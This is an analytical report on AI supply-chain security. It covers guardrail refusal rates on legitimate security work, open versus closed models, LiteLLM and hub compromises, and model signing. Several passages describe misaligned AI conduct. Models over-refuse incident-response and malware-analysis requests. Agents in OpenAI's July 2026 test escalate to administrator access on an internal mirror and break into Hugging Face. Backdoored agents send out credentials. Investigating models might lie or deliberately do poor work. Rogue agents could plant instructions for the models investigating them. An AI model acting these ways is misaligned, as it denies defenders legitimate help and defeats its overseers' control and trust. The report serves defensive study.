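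| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The zero for log analysis seems to contradict what happened at Hugging Face. This is probably because the students' questions about logs contained little that looked like an attack, while Hugging Face submitted large amounts of real attack code. The figure for malware analysis is probably a better guide to requests like Hugging Face's.

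Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of those that didn't. When a request also contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", they refused 50% of the time. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would explain part of the difference. To check, the researchers removed the mention from those requests and asked again, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall could come from retrying requests that a model had refused the first time.

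Campbell and colleagues think models may have learned to treat a claim of authorisation as a trick, since attackers make the same claim. They recommend training models on their mistaken refusals and letting them consider more of the conversation. Better training could reduce refusals of harmless requests, but it can't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can paste in a log and pose as a responder. A provider that wants to be sure has to verify the customer's identity outside the conversation.

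The models in the study are from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date, but the problem has persisted. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes triggering Anthropic's new guardrails in April 2026 after asking about configuration options in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code.

Open-weight models can also refuse requests. Llama 3.3, the open model in the study, refused 6.6%, compared with 10.2% for GPT-4o and 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But someone who has an open model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

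Even a low refusal rate is a serious obstacle to automated analysis. If a team splits a log into 100 requests and a model refuses each one at random with 2% probability, the chance of at least one refusal is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). In practice the refusals wouldn't be random, because guardrails are most likely to block the parts of the log that contain the attack.

### Whether attackers face no limit

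The July attack is weak evidence for this premise. OpenAI's agents faced few limits because OpenAI was running a test with reduced refusals and without the filters it uses for customers (OpenAI, 2026). In its August report, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have identified the attack as unsafe. When Hugging Face wrote that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy", it didn't yet know whose agents had carried out the attack.

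Providers can disrupt criminals who use hosted models. Anthropic (2026) describes misuse of its Claude models, including cyber operations, that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report can't show how much misuse went undetected, but the attackers Anthropic disrupted had to find a new account or another tool.

The premise is much closer to the truth for attackers who use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks. So the lack of guardrails that let Hugging Face analyse its logs would also let a criminal plan an attack.

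The main weakness in the argument from July is that attackers escape guardrails largely because open-weight models exist, so their escape can't simply count in favour of releasing more of these models. Supporters of open weights can answer that the existing models are already public and will stay available, so responders are worse off if they alone refuse to use them. That is a good reason for a security team to keep an open model ready, but a weaker reason to publish the next, more capable one.

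Z.ai seems to take the risk seriously. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to complete safety work.

### Secrets in-house, or trusted access

Hugging Face says it kept the attackers' data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company by running GLM-5.2 itself. This claim is well supported. The benefit is smaller for credentials than for customers' personal data or private code, because a company should revoke the credentials anyway.

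The main alternative is trusted access, in which a provider loosens its guardrails for security workers it has vetted. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its scheme after the breach, and Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program. If Hugging Face had already had such access when it opened the logs, a hosted model might have analyzed them without being blocked by guardrails. The security company PromptArmor is less sure that trusted access would have helped, because these schemes often cover only some of a provider's models.

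The outside investigation of the July attack is evidence that a closed model can do this work. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Patel that the team relied "extremely heavily" on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' records. OpenAI was cooperating with the investigation, as a provider would under trusted access.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had carried out the attack. Cotra admitted that the team had no protection against a model that lied or deliberately did poor work. Patel sees this as a reason to have many independently developed models, since one with a different origin might be more likely to expose another's misconduct. Cotra doubts that open models could keep the most advanced closed ones in check, because the open models will be much weaker, but values them for research.

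Trusted access also leaves a company dependent on decisions it doesn't control, whereas nobody can withdraw a model the company has already downloaded. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the administration to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

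Credentials stolen in a break-in may include the login for a trusted-access account, so responders might have to shut the account down just when they need it. An intruder who used the account before then would have access to a powerful model with loosened guardrails.

A sensible incident response team would arrange both trusted access to a provider's model and a local copy of an open-weight model. The team can normally use the provider's stronger model, and the local copy will still work if the provider refuses a request, a government intervenes or the data is too sensitive to send out.

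### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models have been catching up with closed ones in cyber capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models against older closed models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

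The institute used 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. It also used simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. One network had about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into it fully.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag | Cost, open model | Cost, closed model |
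|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 per task | $15.17 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | About $46 per run | About $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 per task | $12.50 per task |

The costs per task cover only the tasks that both models solved every time. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from seven months earlier, but cost only $1.19 per run. All these costs are based on developers' advertised prices, so a company that runs a model on its own machines would pay a different amount.

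Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* later found a similar gap. The best open model for cyber work on 16 October 2026 was GLM-5.3, which matched the scores of the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI uses its own index, so the two results don't show whether the gap has widened since July. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

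AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download similar capabilities without guardrails. But this helps only defenders who are allowed to use those models for security work, so guardrails that block them waste part of that time.

Open models' lag behind closed ones seems to matter less for reading logs. GLM-5.2 was good enough to reconstruct an attack by closed models that were probably well ahead of it. Understanding a finished attack is probably easier than carrying one out, because the log already records which steps worked. AISI's tests can't confirm this, since they measured offensive skills on simulated networks that had no defenders.

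Attackers can also do a lot with a model six months behind the best available. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Any model that can produce a working attack before people update is good enough for this purpose.

Uren (2026) argues that progress in open-weight models has made the debate over restricting the strongest closed ones moot. The debate probably still matters, because the measured lag of several months between closed and open models gives defenders time to fix things. Cotra considers the leading closed models the greater danger at any given moment, because by the time open models can repeat the July attack, the closed ones will be capable of something worse.

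### When the response model comes from the breached hub

Hugging Face investigated a break-in at its model-distribution service using GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai publishes on that same service. According to noze, the team ran a compressed copy that Nvidia had packaged. Hugging Face found no sign that the intruders had altered any public model, but it could not know this before investigating, and a tampered model could have helped produce a false all-clear.

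A tampered model could leave some of the intruder's actions out of the timeline or fail to list a stolen key. If it ran as an agent with internet access, it could also send credentials to an outside server, as the backdoored agents built by Pallakonda and colleagues did.

An intruder can mislead even a genuine model, because the intruder writes some of the text the model reads. Cotra warns that rogue agents could plant instructions for the models that later investigate them. This risk is the same for hosted and local models.

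Hugging Face advises companies to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident. A team following this advice would download a specific version of the model, along with its configuration files, its chat template and the software that runs it. It would avoid pickle files and custom code. It would then check each file's hash against one published outside the hub, or verify the developer's signature if there is one.

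The developer's own file could still contain a backdoor, so the team should also test the model on logs from an old or staged attack, where the team already knows the right answers, and count how often the model misses a credential or refuses. The team should test the compressed copy it intends to use, since an attacker can build a model that misbehaves only after compression.

The verified copy then has to be stored where an intruder can't reach it. The July agents gained administrator-level access across several clusters, so a model on an ordinary company server might not be safe. Offline storage is better, with the fingerprints kept separately so that nobody can change both at once.

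During an incident, the team would check the fingerprints again and run the model on clean machines with no connection to the internet or the damaged network. Staff would compare the model's main findings with the original logs. They could also give a sample of the logs to a model from another developer, which is unlikely to have been tampered with in the same way.

All this costs money, especially for hardware. One reader of Hugging Face's notice asked whether a much smaller model would be enough for companies without large servers. The July case doesn't show whether it would, because Hugging Face had plenty of computing power. The copy also becomes outdated, so the team would have to replace it periodically and repeat the checks.

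### Damage after entry and the chance of entry

GLM-5.2 helped only after the agents had entered Hugging Face's servers and copied private code. Faster analysis can reduce the harm from such an attack by shortening the time that stolen keys work. It can also lower the chance that an attack survives removal, a term in the formula for the number of victims. It doesn't reduce the number of attempts, and it lowers the chance of entry only indirectly, by showing which flaw to fix before someone else exploits it.

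Whether open weights favour defenders overall depends on how much they help defenders limit the damage from each break-in and how much they help attackers break in. As a made-up example, suppose open models speed up the response enough to halve the damage from each break-in. If they also lead to 50% more break-ins, total damage falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). If break-ins triple, total damage rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The July case is one example of the benefit to defenders, but it doesn't measure how much open models help attackers.

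It also supports open access more than open publication. Hugging Face needed to download GLM-5.2, which it could have done from a website where only Z.ai could publish. Letting others publish was mainly a convenience, because the team could use a compressed copy that Nvidia had already made.

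## How closed services and vetted catalogues compare

A company that doesn't want to download models from strangers can send its requests to a hosted model, choose from a reviewed catalogue, or keep an internal mirror, which is its own copy of outside files. All three reduce the number of people who can get something harmful to the company's staff, but they also make the company more dependent on the remaining suppliers.

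Most of the evidence on closed services and vetted catalogues covers how often attacks succeed and how much harm the successful ones do. Little of it covers how many attacks are attempted, because outsiders seldom hear about failed attacks on closed systems.

### The same five steps

| Step | Hosted service | Vetted catalogue | Internal mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Break into the provider or poison its training data | Pass the review or take over an approved name | Tamper with the outside source or the mirror |
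| Be chosen | Customers already use the service | Approval makes users more trusting | Company software fetches from the mirror by default |
| Take effect | Through the model's answers or the software that connects to it | As on an open hub | As on an open hub |
| Go unnoticed | Customers see only the answers | Anyone who downloads the files can check them | Staff can check the files |
| Survive removal | The provider can replace the model for everyone | Downloaded copies remain | The company can delete the stored copy, but other machines may have their own |

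Closed services and vetted catalogues do best at the first step, probably by a wide margin, because nobody can add a fake model to a closed provider's service just by opening an account. The second step is easier for an attacker who has tampered with a hosted model, since it would reach every customer at their next request under its real name, while a fake model on Hugging Face has to attract users one at a time.

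### What customers of a hosted model can check

Customers of a hosted model receive answers, not files, so a malicious pickle or a repository's custom code can't run on their machines. If the provider loads a malicious file, the code runs on the provider's servers.

Most customers still install software to reach the model, and attackers can tamper with that software. In May 2026 the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones. LiteLLM, a company whose software connects customers to AI models, reports that one of the two Python packages was the one Mistral AI provides for calling its models. The malicious code ran as soon as a program loaded the package.

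Customers of a hosted model can't examine its weights, its chat template or the provider's standing instructions. They also can't be sure that today's model is the same as yesterday's. A provider could switch to a smaller or more compressed model to save money, and an intruder could add a hidden instruction.

Customers can look for signs that a hosted model has been swapped by regularly sending it the same prompts and comparing the answers. Language models vary their wording, so customers have to compare many answers statistically rather than rely on a single difference. If the model has open weights, they can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with those from the hosted model. They can't do this with a closed model, and a legitimate update would also change its answers.

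These tests detect a cheaper substitute model much more reliably than a backdoor. If a substitute gives noticeably different answers to 5% of prompts, a test of 100 random prompts has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). If a backdoor responds to one prompt in a million, the same test has about a 0.01% chance of triggering it. Customers also can't use tools like Microsoft's scanner, because they don't have the weights.

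### Software between the customer and the model

Companies that use several hosted models often send all their requests through a gateway, a program that passes each request to the right provider. The gateway handles every prompt and answer in readable form and holds the API keys that providers use to bill the company. A malicious gateway could copy confidential text, change an answer or add a command to the instructions an agent receives.

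An accidental bug in LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, suggests how hard it would be to notice tampering with requests. For six days in July 2026, two versions rearranged the instructions in certain requests to Claude models on Amazon's cloud. The answers were still correct, but the change stopped the provider from reusing work from earlier requests, and the teams that reported the problem were spending two or three times as much per day as before. According to LiteLLM, the only symptoms were the failed reuse and the higher bill. An attacker who altered requests without raising the cost might leave no symptoms.

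Gateways can also leak keys without an attacker changing anything. In March 2026 LiteLLM found that one of its optional features could write customers' keys into logs that administrators could read.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM started with Trivy, a widely used scanner that checks software for security flaws. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the security company SOCRadar, reports that an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a powerful access token from the Trivy project in late February. Trivy's owner, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials, but not all at once, and some access survived. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

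LiteLLM ran Trivy, a security tool, automatically whenever it built its own software. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why this led to a breach. The build system hadn't pinned Trivy to one version, so it fetched the malicious one. All stages of the build shared one environment, which let Trivy read the credentials stored there. Those credentials were long-lived and could be used to publish LiteLLM.

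The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python software, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. They bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process and did not change its public source code, so anyone reviewing that code would have found nothing wrong. Malicious code in the second version ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM.

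FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the code collected login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and records of typed commands. It encrypted these and sent them to a website whose address looked like LiteLLM's. On clusters, it also tried to read every stored secret and install a lasting backdoor on each machine. SOCRadar adds that the code took keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models, which would let the thieves use those models at the victim's expense.

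FutureSearch, which uses LiteLLM to reach models from many providers, found the attack because a bug made the malware keep starting new copies of itself until it crashed an engineer's machine. Without that bug, the theft could have continued for much longer. The bad version had arrived as a component of a code editor plugin, without anyone there deliberately installing it.

### How long the bad versions were available

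Published accounts differ on how long people could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. Sonatype, which sells package-filtering software, gives at least two hours in *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer*. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the most detailed account, the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI blocked further downloads 1 hour 12 minutes later.

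| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 47,000 |
| Sonatype | At least 2 hours | Not given |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

PyPI's figures are the most convincing, because it runs the registry and its numbers are consistent. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so forty minutes would allow only about 68,000 downloads, even if every one fetched a bad version. Over two and a half hours, 119,000 downloads is a little under half the usual traffic, which matches PyPI's estimate that 40–50% of installations weren't pinned and took the latest version.

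The malicious versions of LiteLLM could also reach users through other packages. FutureSearch examined all 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the malicious versions. The attack did not affect the official LiteLLM container image, which used pinned components, or the company's hosted service, LiteLLM Cloud.

LiteLLM's bad versions got more than 40 times as many downloads in under three hours as the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found got in about a week. This is mostly because computers fetch software updates automatically. A takeover of popular software is clearly much more likely to pass the step where someone must choose the malicious file.

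### Who lost data

In August 2026 the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder attributing all of the data to the roughly 40 minutes when LiteLLM was compromised.

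That is probably wrong. SOCRadar checked the dates for a related set of 2,188 organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) appeared before the malicious LiteLLM versions existed. Those losses probably came from the malicious Trivy scanner. At most 103 organisations first lost data on or after 24 March, although some of the others may have lost more that day. An organisation is in the data if a stolen file seems to have come from its systems, which doesn't show that anyone used the credentials.

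Mercor, an AI startup reportedly valued at $10 billion, is one of the few confirmed victims. The Record reports that Mercor acknowledged a security incident tied to LiteLLM and that a gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken hundreds of gigabytes of the company's data. According to Fortune (2026), the gang posted samples that appeared to include staff messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

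The LiteLLM case is good evidence that customers of closed models can still be exposed to supply-chain attacks, in this case through open-source software from an open registry. A customer who sent requests straight to one provider would have avoided the attack. The case is weak evidence on whether closed or open models are riskier, because companies also use LiteLLM to reach open-weight models that they run themselves.

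The LiteLLM attack depended little on open publication, since the attackers used LiteLLM's own credentials. A registry that admitted only approved publishers would almost certainly have approved LiteLLM.

### The second attack, in October

LiteLLM improved its release process after March, but attackers got through again on 21 October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that the company accidentally published a file containing a key in May. It noticed and deleted the file but never revoked the key. An attacker used the key to enter an internal tool and obtain a token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The March attack had also depended on credentials that were known to be exposed but not fully revoked.

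The malicious version, 1.107.0, was on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and had about 49,000 downloads. Container images that included it remained available for 2 hours 34 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The official image, which had been safe in March, delivered the attack in October. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access.

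Signing didn't help, because the attacker controlled LiteLLM's own pipeline, which signed the malicious release. Checking provenance might have helped more, because the image's build record named a source project that differed from the real one by a single hyphen, a mismatch that a strict automatic check would have rejected.

Enterprise customers who got LiteLLM from its private registry escaped the attack, but so did anyone who had pinned an earlier public version. The case is therefore only a small point in favour of closed distribution.

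### What catalogues and mirrors add

Reviewers for a vetted catalogue can reject pickle files, read custom code and templates, and test a model before listing it. These checks should stop crude attacks like the fake Qwen2 models. They are less useful against a backdoor in the weights, which reviewers have as much trouble finding as anyone else.

A catalogue that takes its contents from an open hub inherits some of the hub's faults. Google's and Microsoft's catalogues listed models under abandoned account names that a stranger could register. Reviewing a model does not protect users from a replacement uploaded later under the same name, unless the catalogue stores the reviewed files itself or checks the files' fingerprints each time.

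An internal mirror can store the files and filter what comes in. Sonatype says its tools blocked the March versions of LiteLLM within seconds of publication, though this is a vendor's account of its own product. A mirror can also help without recognising an attack, by holding back new releases for a while.

PyPI recommends that developers wait, for example three days, before installing new releases, so that somebody has time to discover and remove the bad ones. A three-day wait would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks and two other brief compromises in spring 2026. The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) reports that the compromise of PyTorch Lightning, a tool for training models, lasted 42 minutes, and that of the password manager Bitwarden's command-line program lasted 90 minutes.

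Models would need a longer delay than popular packages, since some malicious uploads to Hugging Face stayed up for more than six months before anyone found them. Almost every computer that runs a popular package fetches a bad version quickly, so somebody soon notices a problem, but a model with a few hundred downloads gets much less attention.

Waiting to install new releases delays security fixes, so some update tools skip the wait for them. Waiting also depends on other people not waiting. FutureSearch discovered the March attack only because its machine crashed, and if everyone had waited three days, nobody would have had that crash until the third day. Automated scanners would still examine new releases immediately, so waiting would still help, but less than it helps the first companies to adopt it.

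### When the mirror is the weak point

OpenAI used an internal mirror, running on JFrog's Artifactory, to let its agents install software without contacting public registries directly. The mirror was meant to reduce the agents' access to the internet, but it became their main route to it.

OpenAI had given many workloads the same mirror credential. On 26 June 2026 agents found a fault that gave this ordinary credential administrator access, and they used that access to run commands on the mirror until 4 July. OpenAI's August report also describes agents substituting an image in an internal package cache, with no sign that anything used the image.

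A mirror protects a company from changes at the outside source but creates a new target that the company's internal systems trust. An attacker who controlled the mirror could reach every machine that fetches from it, much as an attacker who controlled a hub could reach the hub's users, but the harm would be limited to that one company.

OpenAI's agents were already inside the research network when they attacked the mirror. An outside attacker would first have had to get in, so the case is weak evidence of how often mirrors fail in ordinary companies.

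### Repairing a service and recalling a copy

A hosted provider can repair its service for all customers at once. In 2026, LiteLLM fixed a flaw that could let people into protected parts of its gateway without logging in. It updated every LiteLLM Cloud environment before announcing the flaw, while people who ran the gateway themselves had to install the new version. Similarly, a provider that found a backdoor in a hosted model could restore an earlier version without customers having to do anything.

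Nobody can do this with downloaded files, so a copy of one malicious GGUF model was still on Ollama after Hugging Face had removed the original. A hub often can't even contact the people who downloaded a file.

Catalogues and mirrors are in between. The operator of a catalogue for paying customers knows who they are and can warn them, and a company can search its mirror's records to see which machines fetched a bad version. But a mirror can keep a bad file in circulation after the original source deletes it. FutureSearch advised people to clear their stored packages after the March attack, because their computers might otherwise reinstall the malicious version from the local copy.

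A central fix doesn't undo the harm an attack has already done. Removing LiteLLM's malicious versions didn't cancel the stolen keys, so each victim had to replace its own. A customer would likewise have to change its passwords if a hosted agent had already sent them to an attacker.

The power to change a model for every customer is also a risk, because an intruder who gained it could replace a good model with a bad one. Customers couldn't keep the old version unless the provider let them.

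Some customers can also get fixes before others. LiteLLM plans to send fixes for its most severe flaws to organisations on its private registry first and publish them later, because AI agents can, it argues, quickly turn a public fix into an attack on people who haven't updated. Until a fix is published, everyone else remains exposed to any attacker who finds the flaw independently or obtains the private fix.

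### Incidents that outsiders can't see

Nearly all the known malicious models come from open hubs. This must be partly because outsiders can search an entire open collection but cannot search a closed provider's servers. For example, according to The Next Web, the company Koi Security audited all 2,857 add-ons in ClawHub, an open registry for AI agents, and found that 341 were malicious.

Even a large gap in public incident counts could disappear or reverse after adjusting for the share of incidents that outsiders learn about. Suppose the public knows of 20 incidents at open hubs and four at closed services. If outsiders learn of half the incidents in both places, the real totals are 40 and 8. If they learn of half at the hubs but only a twentieth at the closed services, the totals are 40 and 80. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real shares.

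The compromise of OpenAI's mirror is one case where the public learned about a security failure inside a closed company. Staff found the administrator-level compromise on 5 July and reported the fault to JFrog the next day. OpenAI made its first public disclosure on 21 July, after its agents had also broken into Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard about the mirror.

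The agents had administrator access to that mirror for about nine days, compared with about two and a half days inside Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, but staff traced it to a test and decided not to stop the run. The comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI, because its staff knew the activity came from their own evaluation. Still, closed systems don't necessarily detect intruders sooner.

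Victims often stay silent, whatever kind of supplier the attack came through. Martin found that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from the October version of LiteLLM, which was downloaded 49,000 times. Openness made the malicious release visible within hours, but the harm happened inside companies that had little reason to disclose it.

The lack of known attacks through hosted models is therefore reassuring about obvious attacks but not subtle ones. If a provider's model began sending thousands of customers to a fraudulent website, somebody would very likely notice and report it. But a model that gave slightly worse security advice to one company could do so for years without anyone recording an attack.

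## How the security of a shared repository is assessed

Outsiders hear about attacks on open hubs far more often than attacks on closed services, so the number of known attacks is a poor measure of a hub's safety. An assessor can instead examine the hub's defences. Most defences affect how likely an attack is to succeed. Account protection and upload rules can also reduce the number of attempts, and removing malicious files quickly limits the harm from each successful attack.

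### What an outsider can check

| Defence | What an outsider can check | What usually only staff can see |
|---|---|---|
| Account protection | Which login methods and access tokens the hub offers | How many publishers use the stronger ones |
| Upload rules | Who can upload, and in which formats | Which uploads the hub blocks |
| Isolation of file processing | Very little | What an attacker could reach from the machines that open uploads |
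| Scanning | Verdicts on test files and known attacks | Private rules |
| Version history | Every recorded change | Changes to stored files that leave no record |
| Signing | Whether a signature is valid, and whose it is | How well the signer guards the key |
| Removal speed | Time from a public report to removal | Time taken over problems that staff found themselves |
| Disclosure after incidents | Whether the hub's account fits the outside evidence | Incidents that the hub never disclosed |

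Isolating file processing would have mattered most in the July 2026 intrusion, but it is the hardest defence for outsiders to check, so they usually rely on an independent audit instead. Hugging Face's *Security* documentation page lists a SOC 2 Type 2 certification, for which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over several months. The company already advertised this certification before OpenAI's agents found overly broad permissions and long-lived credentials in its network, so the certification doesn't rule out serious weaknesses.

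Scanning is easier to check, but the lack of a warning doesn't always mean that a file passed its scan. According to Hugging Face, a file with neither an "ok" nor an "infected" badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. An assessor should count such files separately rather than as clean.

### The package repository principles

*Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) is the closest thing to a standard checklist for hubs. It was written for a working group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, together with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. In it, "package repository" means a whole service such as PyPI, so the equivalent here is a hub, not a single model's page. The published version is still 0.1, from February 2024.

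The principles have four tracks, each with levels from 0 (very little security) to 3 (advanced). These are some of the criteria:

| Track | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Offers a second login step, such as codes from an app | Requires it for critical packages | Requires it for all maintainers |
| Authorization | Access tokens that work only for chosen packages | Separate roles for managing people and publishing | Short-lived publishing tokens; automatic cancelling of leaked ones |
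| General | A policy that protects people who report flaws; steps against lookalike names | Malware detection; no reuse of a deleted package's name and version | Regular security reviews; a public log of events |
| Download tools | Can pin a package | Warn about known flaws during installation | Can list a program's components |

Cable and Steindler want every service to work towards at least level 1 and call level 3 "more aspirational", especially for smaller ones. CISA (2024) announced the levels as voluntary.

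Most of the criteria are about whether a hub has a feature, not how well the feature works. A hub that "takes steps to detect malware" meets that criterion even if its scanner misses most new attacks. The principles were designed for ordinary software, so they have no criteria for backdoors in weights, harmful chat templates or fake popularity. They also have no criterion for whether a hub opens uploads in isolation, although a regular security review might cover that.

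### SLSA and government guidance

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) measures something narrower, which is how well a user can trace a finished package back to its source. Its current version is 1.2, according to SLSA's *What's new*. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

| Level | Requirement | Protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of who built the package, how and from what | Mistakes, since the record is easy to forge |
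| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | The service also separates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from them | Tampering during the build |

An installer that required a level 3 build record from LiteLLM's own build system would have rejected the malicious versions of March 2026, which bypassed the normal release process. That check would not have been enough in the October attack, because LiteLLM's own pipeline signed the malicious release. Users would also have had to notice that the build record listed the wrong source project.

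PyPI's *security model* has a similar warning about trusted publishing, which gives a build system a short-lived upload token so it doesn't have to store a permanent one. Trusted publishing doesn't show whether anyone changed the package before or after the build, and a weak build system can be as dangerous as a stolen password.

SLSA suits models less well than other software. A compiler can rebuild most programs in minutes, but few people could afford to retrain a large model to check its record. Even an accurate record that names the training data doesn't show whether the data was poisoned. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found a declared training dataset for only 7.1% of 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, and a declared base model for 29.6%. Publishers supply these details themselves, so a dishonest one could invent them.

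A proposed SLSA track for outside components would suit companies that keep internal mirrors. The first level requires a list of every component, the second requires all components to pass through a controlled route, and the third requires that route to be impossible to bypass. Each company chooses its own scans and waiting periods but must produce a signed record of what it did. The track was still a draft in November 2026, according to SLSA's *current activities*.

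Governments have mostly offered advice without scores. In May 2025 CISA, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies abroad advised organisations to track where their training data comes from and to protect it with hashes and digital signatures. CISA's July 2026 guidance, which is stricter about models whose training data is undisclosed, also gives no scores.

### How model signing works

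Signing lets a user check that a model's files are the ones a particular publisher released. The main format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software's release in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) introduced the format that June.

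To sign a model, the publisher's software calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of every file in it. The software then lists the file names and hashes and signs the list with the publisher's private key, producing a signature that nobody could make without the key. The publisher uploads the list and signature alongside the model.

After downloading the model, the user's software checks the signature on the list of file hashes with the publisher's public certificate. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list. If anything differs, the software should stop before loading the model, because a malicious pickle file can run code during loading.

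On a powerful server, hashing a model with 8 billion parameters takes about a second, and hashing one with 405 billion takes about half an hour. Checking the signature takes milliseconds.

Publishers who don't want to guard a permanent signing key can use Sigstore, a free signing service. The publisher logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without detection. A company that monitors the log can find the entry if an attacker signs a model in its name.

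A valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's key or account signed these exact files, but not that the files are safe, because an attacker can sign a backdoored model too. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* makes this distinction about the company's older system, in which publishers sign each change to a repository. The user also has to check whose signature it is, since the account behind the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed its files under its own name.

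A signature covers only the files it lists. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and configuration files, which people often edit afterwards. An attacker can change those files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole package and checking the signature before use exposes such changes.

### Signatures on compressed models

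A developer's signature usually covers the full-precision model, but people who run models at home mostly use a compressed GGUF copy that someone else made. That person can sign the copy, but the signature shows only who made it. A user would have to repeat the compression and get an identical file to confirm that the copy comes from the developer's weights.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether this was possible for the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained suitable files. None of the 198 recorded everything needed. All of them lacked details of the software environment, such as the compiler and type of processor, for which the GGUF format has no field. Only 19 of the 198 model cards named the version of the compression tool.

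These details matter because some processors combine a multiplication and an addition in one step, which rounds the result slightly differently. This can lead the tool to choose different scaling values, which change the stored weights. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher disclosed more than most. The published information was enough to reproduce only one file. When they supplied the missing settings, seven of the eight were identical to the published files on an ordinary PC processor.

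The problem looks fixable, because turning off the combined step made the results agree across the two kinds of computer compared and hardly affected quality in the one model tested for it. For comparison, people can already reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux operating system, in regular rebuild tests.

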